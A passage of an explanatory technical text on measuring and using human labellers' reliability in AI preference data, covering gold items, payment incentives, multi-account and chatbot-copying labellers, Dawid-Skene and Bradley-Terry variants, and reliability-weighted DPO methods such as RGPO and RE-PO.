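### Saving effort on long items, or after a good start

A fixed price per comparison pays less per minute for long responses than for short ones, which encourages people to skim the long ones. Paying more for harder items didn't work as a remedy when Hettiachchi and colleagues tried it with the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces. The researchers scored each box from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlapped the correct one, with 0 for a missed face.

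The average was 73.7 with two price levels, one for images with up to seven faces and one for images with more. It fell to 69.1 when the price rose with each face, and to 59.5 when workers got a small base payment and a bonus for each additional correct box. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect people were unwilling to do extra work without guaranteed payment. For preference data, a developer should at least include long pairs among the gold items, so that skimming them lowers a labeller's score.

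Labellers can also earn a good score and then stop trying. Suppose someone with 180 correct answers out of 200 starts guessing. On average, it takes 65 more gold answers for their beta score to fall below 0.8. If a tenth of the items are gold, they will have labelled about 650 items by then. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, and starting from a typical score for someone who is 90% accurate, the drop takes only four gold answers, or about 40 items.

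Hettiachchi and colleagues saw quality decline over time when workers had no gold items or had them only at the start, but hold steady when gold items kept appearing. Timing also affects the financial incentive. If Elena knows her tally, she has no financial reason to read the remaining items carefully once eight matches have earned her the bonus or three misses have lost it. Under the linear contract, the next gold item still pays $8.

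### Several accounts, or a chatbot

One person with several accounts gets several chances to pass a test. Someone who guesses has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 gold items right. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. A new account also lets a labeller escape a bad record. If every newcomer starts at 0.85, based on how earlier labellers performed, a labeller with a score of 0.6 gains by abandoning that account and opening another.

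A person with several accounts can also distort a vote. If their reliability is 0.7 and they vote through three accounts, the weighting formula puts the odds at about 13 to 1 in favour of their answer, when they should be 2.3 to 1. To defend against this, a developer can check identities before paying, look for accounts that repeatedly make the same unusual mistakes, and hold back well-paid work until an account has a long record.

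A labeller who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice is harder to catch. Paying for gold matches makes this more tempting, because the labeller can get them with almost no effort. If the developer chose gold items whose answers a reward model predicted with high confidence, a chatbot's answers will probably match most of them too. The labeller then gets a high score, but their ordinary labels record the chatbot's choices instead of their own preferences. When several labellers use the same chatbot, they repeat the same errors, so their votes are no longer independent.

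Asking labellers for written reasons offers limited protection, since a chatbot can write those too. A better check is to use items on which popular chatbots choose the wrong response and experts can prove that it is wrong. If careful labellers get such items right 80% of the time, a careful labeller would miss eight or more out of ten less than once in 10,000 tries. Someone copying a chatbot would miss nearly all of them. Developers would have to keep replacing these items as chatbots improve, and could still fail to catch people who use a less common chatbot.

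### Showing labellers the answers

Gold items don't have to stay secret. With visible gold, labellers answer an item as usual and then immediately see the correct answer. In the face-box experiment, workers saw their own boxes next to the correct ones, with an accuracy score for each and the number of faces they had missed.

Hettiachchi and colleagues used 140 images, ten for each number of faces from 1 to 14. They recruited from more than 8,000 workers who had already qualified for this kind of task and kept a separate pool for each version of the experiment.

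| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| Visible gold only at the start | 75.5 |
| One visible gold item for every four others | 75.5 |
| Visible gold often at first, then less often | 75.7 |
| One for every four others, with a bonus | 74.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

The versions without a bonus warned workers that poor results would exclude them from future tasks. Results with the bonus and with the warning did not differ significantly. The improved version used the third schedule in the table and added a banner showing each worker's running accuracy and performance tier. It also included bonuses, gave workers more gold items after a failure, and blocked workers who failed three times in a row and had a low overall average.

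Seeing the answers can encourage effort by showing workers that someone is checking and that poor work has consequences. It can also teach them what the developer wants, which improves their work without extra effort. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Workers in the improved version averaged 168 seconds per image, compared with 183 without visible gold, so there is no sign that they worked longer. The largest gains came on images with many faces, where it is easiest to stop early.

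Some of the gain may come from which workers stayed, because the improved version could block poor workers and many people left the visible-gold versions after a few images. The smaller differences are also uncertain. Only 24 people worked without visible gold, and the significance tests didn't treat the worker as the unit of analysis, so a few unusually good or bad workers could account for a gap of two points.

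A developer collecting preference labels could train labellers on gold items with visible answers and score them on a separate hidden set. Labellers could then share the visible answers without distorting the scores, and report any that look wrong. But visible answers may teach labellers to imitate the experts. That is useful when the experts have found a bug, and less clearly useful when their answer is a matter of taste.

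### Paying for honest answers

A labeller who disagrees with the experts earns more from gold items by guessing what the experts think than by reporting their own view, so care and honesty are separate goals. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) proposes a principal-agent model that covers both, and defines three properties that a payment scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness.

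A scheme is Bayes-Nash incentive compatible if reporting honestly is each person's best choice when everyone else reports honestly. This isn't enough by itself, because a scheme that only pays people for agreeing also rewards a group that always clicks the left-hand response. The first property is presumably meant to exclude such outcomes, in which nobody reads the responses.

Manyika and colleagues suggest a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement. It is a form of peer prediction, which pays people based on how their answers compare with one another's. They "hope to prove" that it can satisfy all three properties, so truthful reporting is not yet guaranteed.

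### When users choose the prompts

Chatbot developers also collect preferences from users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two responses to a request and lets them choose the better one. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully. The developer can't insert gold items, because users write their own prompts. It also can't expect users to judge the same pair twice.

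Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models. If careful users prefer model A's responses 74% of the time, someone who chooses A only half the time may be clicking at random. The probability that a user chooses A is

P(A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which careful users prefer A, and η is this user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A about 37 times in 50, and someone with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. Luck typically moves either count by three or four. If the models are equally good, everyone averages 25 and the method can't tell users apart.

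The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each person's clicks to estimate how attentive they are. It revises the guess to fit those estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The clicks alone can't determine both μ and η. If all users pick A 60% of the time, they may all be attentive, with μ at 0.6, or mostly guessing, with μ at 1 and η at 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.74, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.06, a quarter of the gap between μ and 0.5, so estimates of attentiveness could be off by a similar proportion. Ranking users is easier because, among users with the same number of clicks, those who choose A more often always rank higher.

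Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. When a simulated user paid attention, a reward model chose the response, and otherwise the choice was random. They then trained a small language model on the choices, with and without the least attentive fifth of users. On prompts from one dataset, removing those users raised the trained model's win rate against its original version from 63% to 67% in one simulated population and from 58% to 64% in another. On HelpSteer3 prompts, the win rate rose from 67% to 73% in the first population and from 67% to 68% in the second.

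They also varied the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the responses. Filtering gave a win rate of 64% when μ was 0.98 or 0.74, and 59% when it was 0.5, the same as without filtering. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness instead of the estimates gave 67% in all three cases. A very weak second model makes inattentive users easier to find, but Cai and Li warn that too large a difference in quality can harm training.

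The same reward model made every attentive user's choices in the simulation, so they all had the same taste, unlike real users. Suppose model A is better than model B overall, but careful users prefer it only 55% of the time for coding. An attentive programmer would then appear to have an attentiveness of about 0.2. Someone who prefers model B's shorter answers would appear even less attentive. Cai and Li propose grouping users or prompts by topic, which would help the programmer but not the person with unusual taste.

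They also suggest rewarding attentive feedback with credit points or badges. These rewards would give users a reason to learn the stronger model's style and choose it every time.

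## Can reliability be estimated without gold items?

Gold items take expert time, and labellers can learn to recognise them. If several people judge the same items, a developer can instead estimate each person's reliability from the pattern of agreement in their ordinary labels. The crudest way is to count how often each labeller matches the majority, but careless labellers also help decide the majority. Better methods estimate the true answers and the labellers' reliability together, using each estimate to improve the other.

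### The Dawid-Skene method

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It treats the guess as correct and fills in a confusion matrix for each labeller. It then uses the matrices to work out how probable each answer is for every item, which gives a better guess. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. The method uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Cai and Li also applied to users' clicks.

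Suppose Priya, Ben and Cleo compare the same ten pairs of responses.

| Pairs | Priya | Ben | Cleo | Majority | Chance that A is better, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | A | A | A | 91% |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | 76% |
| 4 | A | A | B | A | 85% |
| 5 | B | A | A | A | 41% |
| 6, 7 | B | A | B | B | 27% |
| 8, 9, 10 | B | B | A | B | 17% |

In the five pairs where the majority prefers A, each labeller says A four times. In the other five, where the majority prefers B, Priya never says A, Ben says it twice and Cleo three times. As with the beta score, adding one imaginary answer of each kind avoids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Priya's estimated chance of saying A is then 5/7 if A is better and 1/7 if B is better, so her vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 5. Ben's vote for A multiplies them by 5/3, and Cleo's by only 5/4 because she often says A when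 B is better. A vote for B multiplies the same odds by 1/3 if it comes from Priya, 1/2 if it comes from Ben and 2/3 if it comes from Cleo.

In pair 5, Priya prefers B and the other two prefer A. The odds for A are 1/3 × 5/3 × 5/4, or about 0.69, so the probability that B is better is now 59%. In the next round, the method recalculates the matrices with pair 5 counted as 0.41 of an A and 0.59 of a B, and the chance that A is better falls to 39%. Nobody has checked pair 5, so Priya could still be wrong, and ten pairs are far too few for a real estimate.

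Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested this method and several relatives on four collections of language labels that had gold answers. On two of the collections, the majority vote was as accurate as any of the models. On the third, where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid-Skene was right on 92% of items and the majority vote on 90%. The fourth came from an online game in which players judged what phrases in a text refer to. A handful of good players produced most of the labels, and many weaker players produced the rest. Dawid-Skene was right on 94% of these items and the majority vote on 88%.

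Dawid-Skene also estimated the players' accuracy better than the majority vote did. Across all players, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.88 with Dawid-Skene and 0.77 with the majority vote. Among 19 established good players, it was 0.99 and 0.65. One self-confessed spammer nearly always answered that a phrase introduced something new. Because that is the most common correct answer, a plain accuracy score gives such a player a lot of credit. The confusion matrix shows that the player gave the same answer whatever the truth, so the player's votes have almost no effect on the estimated labels.

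A full matrix requires a lot of data because it contains two unknown numbers per labeller for two options, and 42 for a 7-point scale. Some methods, such as ZenCrowd, keep just one number per labeller, according to *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023). Others pull each labeller's matrix towards the average for all labellers, much as a prior based on earlier labellers does for a beta score. This worked well on three of the collections that Paun and colleagues tested, but reached only 89% on the game. They suspect that the players formed two groups of very different ability, so the overall average suited neither.

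The collection from the game had about seven labels per item, and the other three had ten. Preference datasets usually have fewer, and with only one label per item, Dawid-Skene has no other labels to compare it with.

### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons can reveal mistakes even when no two people judge the same pair. Suppose most labellers who compare A with B prefer A, and most who compare B with C prefer B. Someone who prefers C to A has probably made a mistake, although nobody else compared those two. CrowdBT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses this kind of evidence by adding a reliability β to the Bradley-Terry model for each labeller:

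P(labeller prefers A) = β × P(A > B) + (1 − β) × P(B > A)

A labeller with β = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with β = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with β = 0 consistently reverses the model's preferences. If A scores 2 points more than B, a labeller with β = 0.9 prefers A 80% of the time, compared with 88% under the ordinary model. The method alternates between estimating the items' scores and the labellers' reliability. The original version still uses gold items to set the starting values of β, according to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

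Their own model puts the reliability inside the exponent:

P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

β runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 describes someone who clicks at random, and −1 describes someone who reverses every preference. Values between 0 and 1 describe the half-hearted labeller from the earlier payment models, who makes mistakes mainly on close pairs. Under CrowdBT, by contrast, a labeller with β = 0.9 is wrong at least 10% of the time even on the most obvious pairs.

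To fit the model, Shejole and colleagues hold the scores fixed while they update each labeller's β, then hold the β values fixed while they update the scores. A mathematical substitution gives each update an exact formula. For one labeller,

β = Σd / (2Σκd²)

where d is the score of the item the labeller chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and κ is a weight that the algorithm calculates from its current estimates. The weight starts at 1/4 for a labeller whose β is zero. Suppose such a labeller judges four pairs with gaps of 1 point and picks the higher-scoring item in three. The sum of d is 2 and the sum of d² is 4, so the first update sets β to 1. If they pick the higher-scoring item twice, β stays at 0, and if they pick it once, β becomes −1. Each full round makes the recorded choices more probable, or at least no less so, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't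 the best one.

In one simulation, 500 workers had reliability values (β) spread evenly from −1 to 1, so half of them tended to choose the worse item. Plain Bradley-Terry did badly regardless of the number of comparisons. The models with a reliability value for each worker did much better, and the new algorithm did better than CrowdBT when there were fewer than about eight comparisons per worker.

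On real data, the differences were much smaller. One dataset contains 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two people looks older, checked against the people's actual ages. The other contains 11,763 judgements by 624 workers about which of two passages is harder to read, checked against standard reading levels. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

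| Method | Ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| FactorBT, which also models biases such as clicking one side | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| New algorithm | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the age data, the new algorithm gains only 0.2 percentage points over the plain model. The organisers had already used gold items with large age gaps to remove poor workers, which probably left little for the reliability estimates to correct. An earlier algorithm that uses the same formula scored 79.20%, so the new one's main advantage is speed, at about 7 seconds compared with 83. CrowdBT did best on the reading data, where the original study doesn't report how it handled spammers.

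The researchers then added simulated spammers to the age data. Some clicked at random, some favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately chose the wrong answer. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, still a minority, the plain model's ranking got much worse, while the new algorithm and the methods most similar to it held up best.

These models rank a fixed set of items, each of which appears in many comparisons. In AI preference data, a response may appear in only one comparison, so its score is little help in judging the labeller. A reward model could connect different prompts by predicting scores from the text. Shejole and colleagues leave a version for RLHF to future work.

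### Learning reliability during fine-tuning

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while they fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. The tasks are multiple-choice questions and text classification, and they have correct answers, or at least gold labels that the researchers treat as correct. For a question with K options, the method assumes

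P(labeller gives answer y) = β × P(model gives y) + (1 − β)/K

A labeller with β = 1 answers as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 picks at random. Training adjusts the model and every labeller's β together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose there are four options and the model gives a labeller's answer a probability of 5%. The formula raises that probability to 7% if β is 0.9 and to 23% if β is 0.1. A labeller's β therefore falls if the model repeatedly gives their answers a low probability. Once β is low, the labeller's answers have little effect on the model. No two people need to label the same item, because the model connects the items.

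To check the estimates, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three labellers who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. They describe β as the probability of a correct label, but under their formula, a labeller can also be right by guessing at random. If the model is always right, a labeller with accuracy p should therefore have β = (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K). The table shows the learned values of β, with the expected values in brackets.

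| Questions | Options | Right 90% | Right 50% | Right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.89 (0.88) | 0.39 (0.38) | 0.02 (0) |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.82 (0.87) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.02 (0) |
| ARC | 4 | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.71 (0.33) | 0.21 (0) |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.99 (0.85) | 0.82 (0.25) | 0.00 (0) |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.30 (0.80) | 0.01 (0) | 0.00 (0) |

The estimates were very close to the labellers' true reliability on RiddleSense and OpenBookQA, but the middle labeller's estimate was far too high on ARC and PubMedQA. The estimates ranked the three labellers correctly on every benchmark, though three labellers are easy to rank. With five or ten labellers of graded accuracy, the rank correlation between true and learned reliability was between 0.82 and 1.

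The estimate for the best labeller is worst on PIQA, where questions have two options. If the model gives a labeller's answer a probability of 60%, the formula predicts that answer 60% of the time for a perfectly reliable labeller and 50% of the time for a random one. With five options, those figures would be 60% and 20%, so each label would provide much more evidence about β. If the model gives two options equal probability, the label provides no evidence about β. Having only two options is therefore a problem for preference data, where the basic choice is between two responses.

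Someone who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions is also far worse than random. Their labels would be useful if reversed, but β can't be negative in REALM, so it can at best ignore them.

The method also ran on labels from real crowd workers, and the values it learned tracked how often each worker matched the gold answers. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, for example, workers matched the gold answers between 9% and 100% of the time. But the researchers had used the gold answers to pick the workers with the highest and lowest agreement, which makes good and bad workers easier to tell apart than in an ordinary group. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than models trained without reliability estimates when labellers varied widely in reliability, but not when the labellers were trained raters who were all about equally good.

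### When most labellers share an error

Suppose five people compare 100 pairs of responses. Three have misread the instructions and mark the worse response as better, so they are right only 10% of the time. The other two are right 90% of the time. Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, which is mostly wrong, and estimates that the three are about 90% accurate and the other two about 10%. The opposite answers, with each labeller's reliability reversed, would fit the labels equally well, so more labels from the same people can't show which version is right.

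The same problem affects Bradley-Terry models that allow negative reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows that reversing all the scores and all the labellers' reliability values leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In simulations where each labeller judged different pairs, the paper's method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one who reversed every preference, but the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable labeller and three reversed ones. With ten labellers, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered reversed ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal.

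Even when most labellers were reliable, the method needed to start with equal or nearly equal scores. Small random differences between the starting scores did little harm. When the differences were large, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable labellers and one reversed labeller.

REALM can sometimes work even when most labellers are unreliable, presumably because the language model can already answer some of the questions correctly. In one experiment on PIQA, a single labeller was right 90% of the time and all the others were right 10% of the time. The model's accuracy fell from 65% with three labellers to 54% with five and 44% with ten. Random guessing would give 50%, so with ten labellers the model had started to learn the wrong answers.

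A few gold items can show whether the labellers' combined answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. In the example with five labellers, the combined answers are either about 99% right or about 99% wrong, so one gold item shifts the odds between these two possibilities by a factor of more than 100. Paun and colleagues used about five gold items for each possible answer to resolve a similar ambiguity. These few items serve the whole project, whereas rating each labeller from gold items alone takes tens of answers per person.

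*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) avoids the ambiguity without gold items by excluding solutions in which labellers are adversarial. This works if labellers are generally better than random, but it would rule out the correct solution if most have misread the instructions.

Gold items can establish that the majority is usually right without correcting the errors it makes on some items. Suppose Maya, Tom and five others compare 100 pairs of Python functions, and in 20 of them the neater function crashes on some inputs. Maya and four of the others never run the code, so they get those 20 wrong and the other 80 right. Tom and one colleague run everything and get all 100 right. Dawid-Skene would estimate Maya's accuracy at close to 100% and Tom's at about 80%, when the true figures are 80% and 100%. Because the majority is right on 80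 pairs, five gold items chosen at random would probably show that it is usually right and leave Tom with the lower score.

Choosing gold items from the 20 difficult pairs helps only partly. If experts settle ten of them and the developer runs the method again, Maya and Tom each appear to be right on 90 of the 100 pairs. On the remaining ten difficult pairs, the five people who didn't run the code still outvote the two who did, because the method treats the five people's errors as independent.

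However, the developer can see from the labels that Tom and his colleague appear to have made the same 20 mistakes. If they had each got 20% of the pairs wrong independently, they would share only about four mistakes. Han and colleagues use posterior predictive checks, which compare patterns in the real labels with those the fitted model would produce. A check of this kind on shared mistakes would pick out these 20 pairs, and the developer could send them to experts.

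### Combining expert and crowd labels

The simplest way to combine gold items with agreement between labellers is to enter the gold answers into Dawid-Skene as known and estimate the rest. A developer can also use each labeller's gold record as the prior for their confusion matrix and update it with their ordinary labels. Reliability estimates for people who have answered many gold items would then depend less on agreement with other labellers than estimates for newcomers would.

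Developers can use the same idea to evaluate an AI model. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a Bayesian model that combines a small number of expert labels with a larger number of crowd labels to estimate how well an AI model performs on tasks with two possible answers. Meta has used Maven on models in production. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that its estimates are less biased than estimates from crowd labels alone and vary less than estimates from expert labels alone.

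A simpler correction shows why combining expert and crowd labels helps. Suppose an AI model is right 80% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the estimate of its accuracy would typically be off by 4 percentage points. With 10,000 crowd labels, the random error would typically be less than half a point, but if one crowd label in ten is wrong at random, the model would appear to be only 74% accurate. The developer could ask experts to relabel 100 of the crowd's items, subtract the model's accuracy under the crowd labels from its accuracy under the expert labels on those items, and add the difference to the full crowd estimate. This removes the bias on average and reduces the typical error to about 3.1 points, roughly the same as using 160 expert labels alone.

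Maven estimates the AI model's performance, so it doesn't replace a reputation score for labellers. A related method from Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) evaluates classifiers by combining labelled and unlabelled data.

Language models can also provide labels. *BayesJudge* (2026) combines ratings from experts, crowdworkers and language models on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. The researchers tested it by hiding one person's ratings and predicting them from the others. For experts, predictions based only on other people's ratings were right 43.7% of the time, because the crowdworkers' majority dominated. Using only language models raised this to 59.5%, and using both raised it to 65.3%. For crowdworkers, however, human ratings alone gave the best predictions. Adding language models moved the consensus towards the experts' standard, which helps if the developer wants that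 standard. But language models can share errors, so their agreement with one another doesn't replace expert checks.

### Choosing between the two approaches

| | Gold items | Dawid-Skene | Reliability learned with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Expert time, plus labellers' time on gold items | Several labels per item | Enough labels per person, and a suitable model |
| Main assumption | Gold answers are right and the items represent ordinary work | Most labellers are better than random and make independent errors | The model can learn the true pattern despite the errors |
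| Typical failure | Labellers recognise the gold, or the items are too easy | A shared error looks like the truth | The model learns the shared error |

Methods without gold items can still be expensive. Suppose a project needs labels for 10,000 pairs. If one person judges each pair and a tenth of the work is gold, labellers give about 1,100 extra answers, and experts have to prepare the gold items. Getting three labels for each pair takes 20,000 extra answers. Those labels also make the final data more accurate, but if the developer only wants to rate labellers, it is cheaper to give just a small share of the pairs to more than one person.

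Gold-free scores easily identify labellers who click at random when most of the others are careful. They are less suitable as the only basis for dismissing a labeller, because someone who notices what everyone else misses also gets a low score. On questions of taste or values, so can someone with an uncommon view. A sensible compromise is to use gold-free estimates to find unusual labellers and disputed items, and have experts review those. The experts should also check a random sample of items on which everyone agrees, to find errors that all the labellers share.

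## Does using reliability scores improve the trained model?

A reliability score affects the trained model only if the developer acts on it. The harshest option is to remove low-scoring labellers and all their labels, and a milder one is to keep the labels but give them less weight in training. If labelling is still under way, the developer can also send hard items to higher-scoring labellers or collect more labels on doubtful items.

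The two labellers in the earlier example both get 98% of easy items right, but one gets 85% of hard items right and the other 60%. If half the items are hard and the developer assigns them at random, about 85% of the labels will be right. Giving all the hard items to the better labeller raises this to 91.5% at no extra cost. Collecting more labels can also reduce errors, but it costs more. If every labeller is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, collecting a third label whenever the first two disagree takes 2.3 labels per item on average and cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%.

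Removal and weighting work on labels the developer already has, by changing the training loss.

### How removal and weighting change the loss

Suppose five people compare responses A and B. Three have a reliability of 0.9, and two of them choose A while the third chooses B. The other two people have a reliability of 0.6 and also choose B. With equal weights, the loss for this pair is

−2 log P(A > B) − 3 log P(B > A)

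The loss for this pair alone is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 2/5. Removal and weighting change the two coefficients and therefore the best prediction.

| Treatment | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Best prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Weight each label by its labeller's score | 1.8 | 2.1 | 46% |
| Remove labellers who score below 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
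| Use the probability that A is better | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

The method in the last row combines the votes by Bayes' rule, as log-odds voting does, and trains the model on the resulting probability, called a soft label.

Weights and soft labels differ more when a pair has only one label. Multiplying that label's loss by 0.1 reduces the pair's influence on the model, but the best prediction for the pair is still 100% for the chosen response. A soft label changes the best prediction, for example to 60% if the labeller's reliability is 0.6.

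### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much randomly reversed labels harm the trained model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, some with reversed labels, from UltraFeedback, a dataset built with AI feedback. A reward model then compared its responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the unaltered labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the reversals did no harm. The first model's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

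Other estimates are much higher. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which ten percentage points of extra noise lowered win rates by tens of points. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the same increase led to a drop of four to seven points. The harm evidently depends on the model, the data and the comparison, so neither figure is a general rule.

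Whether reliability scores help also depends on which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which a response's score depended on a few known features. Reversing labels at random mostly made the learned preferences too weak. When the reversals were linked to a feature unrelated to the true preference, the model's error in the direction of the preferences was about 50% larger. A similar problem in real data would be careless labellers who favour long responses.

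Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong, because there are no known correct answers to check them against. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, using a panel of eight highly ranked reward models. They applied it to the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the recorded choice, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. Together, these pairs made up over a quarter of the data, including 39% of the harmlessness comparisons and 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

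The panel can be wrong. Reward models learn from preference data, so they can repeat labellers' mistakes, and all eight can share a bias. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) notes that reward models often give too much weight to length or to agreement with the user, and too little to factual accuracy. The whole panel could therefore outvote a labeller who chose a short, correct answer.

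To find out why the panel and the labels disagreed, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, with the option of calling both responses good or both bad. In some pairs, neither response was better. For example, both responses in a harmlessness pair might explain how to cheat in an exam. In other pairs, one response answered the question and the other asked for more details, and people disagreed about which was more helpful. Clearly mistaken labels were common only where all eight models rejected the label. When most of the new judges also rejected the label in that group, it was clearly mistaken 64% of the time. This figure is rough because the group's sample had only 40 pairs.

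Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that the whole panel rejected, removed the harmlessness pairs with low agreement and kept everything else. A model trained on the result won or tied 77% of comparisons with a model trained on the original data. The test used 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged the responses. This suggests that cleaning helped, but an AI judge may favour the same kinds of responses as the panel. Yeh and colleagues also propose using such a panel during labelling, so that labellers could recheck choices that every model rejects and more people could judge the pairs on which the models disagree.

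### Training on labels of uncertain reliability

Three recent methods use reliability estimates in training: Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) from Huang and colleagues, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO) from Cao and colleagues, and Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO) from Luo and colleagues. All three estimate reliability without gold items.

| | RGPO | RE-PO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
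| What gets a reliability value | Each labeller | Each labeller | Each comparison |
| Label errors in the training data | Real | Real | Injected at random |
| Labeller identities | Real in one dataset, stand-ins in the other | Real in one dataset, none in the others | None |
| Judge of the final model | Language models | Language models | A reward model |

All three build on DPO, which uses the same loss as a reward model but calculates the scores from the language model itself. A response's score is

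β log(probability now / probability before preference training)

where β is a constant. Raising a response's score therefore means making the language model more likely to produce it.

### RGPO: dropping and weighting disputed pairs

RGPO starts by running Dawid-Skene on the labels, with three possible true answers: A, B or a tie. It drops the pairs for which a tie is the most probable answer. For each remaining pair, it sets ties aside and calculates q, the share of the vote for A when each vote counts in proportion to the labeller's estimated reliability. It turns this share into a measure of consensus,

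s = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's DPO loss is then multiplied by

weight = (tanh(s/λ) + 1) / 2

With the default setting, λ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an evenly split one. If three labellers with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 choose A and a fourth, with 0.5, chooses B, the weight is 0.64. The weighting is therefore quite gentle, since even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

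Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which identifies its labellers, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify them. For HelpSteer2, they used the position of each label in the record as a stand-in for the labeller. Labels in the same position may come from many different people, so the HelpSteer2 results provide little evidence about the value of rating individuals.

They added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, trained a Llama model and a Qwen model with each, and tested the results on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts. Models trained with RGPO did better than those trained without it in 32 of 36 comparisons, counting both versions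 of the AlpacaEval win rate.

With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% for Llama and from 50.8% to 52.0% for Qwen. Some of the largest gains came where training without RGPO had made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%; with RGPO, it was 26.1%. For Qwen, training on HelpSteer2 lowered the length-controlled win rate in every case, with or without RGPO.

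Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the pairs. When Llama was trained with DPO on MultiPref, the weights alone raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.2 points. Dawid-Skene without the weights raised it by 1.9 points, and the full method raised it by 2.7.

That gain may come simply from dropping disputed pairs, which a developer can do without rating anyone, so it doesn't establish that rating the labellers helped. A plain vote classed 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while RGPO classed 29% as ties and so trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Training was also about 19% faster, as expected with 19% fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues tried dropping labels that the labellers had marked as uncertain, which gave a smaller gain but removed only 4% of the labels. A closer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing them only by how evenly the votes split.

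### RE-PO: a reliability value for each labeller

RE-PO estimates reliability during training. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice, and η the labeller's reliability. The probability that the label is right is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

RE-PO uses w as a soft label, with the loss

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

and sets each labeller's η to the average w of their labels. In practice it moves η a little after each small batch. This is the CrowdBT model with a language model supplying the scores.

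A label's effect on the score gap is proportional to w − p. In ordinary DPO, w is always 1. The table shows how this effect varies with the labeller and with the probability the model assigns to the choice.

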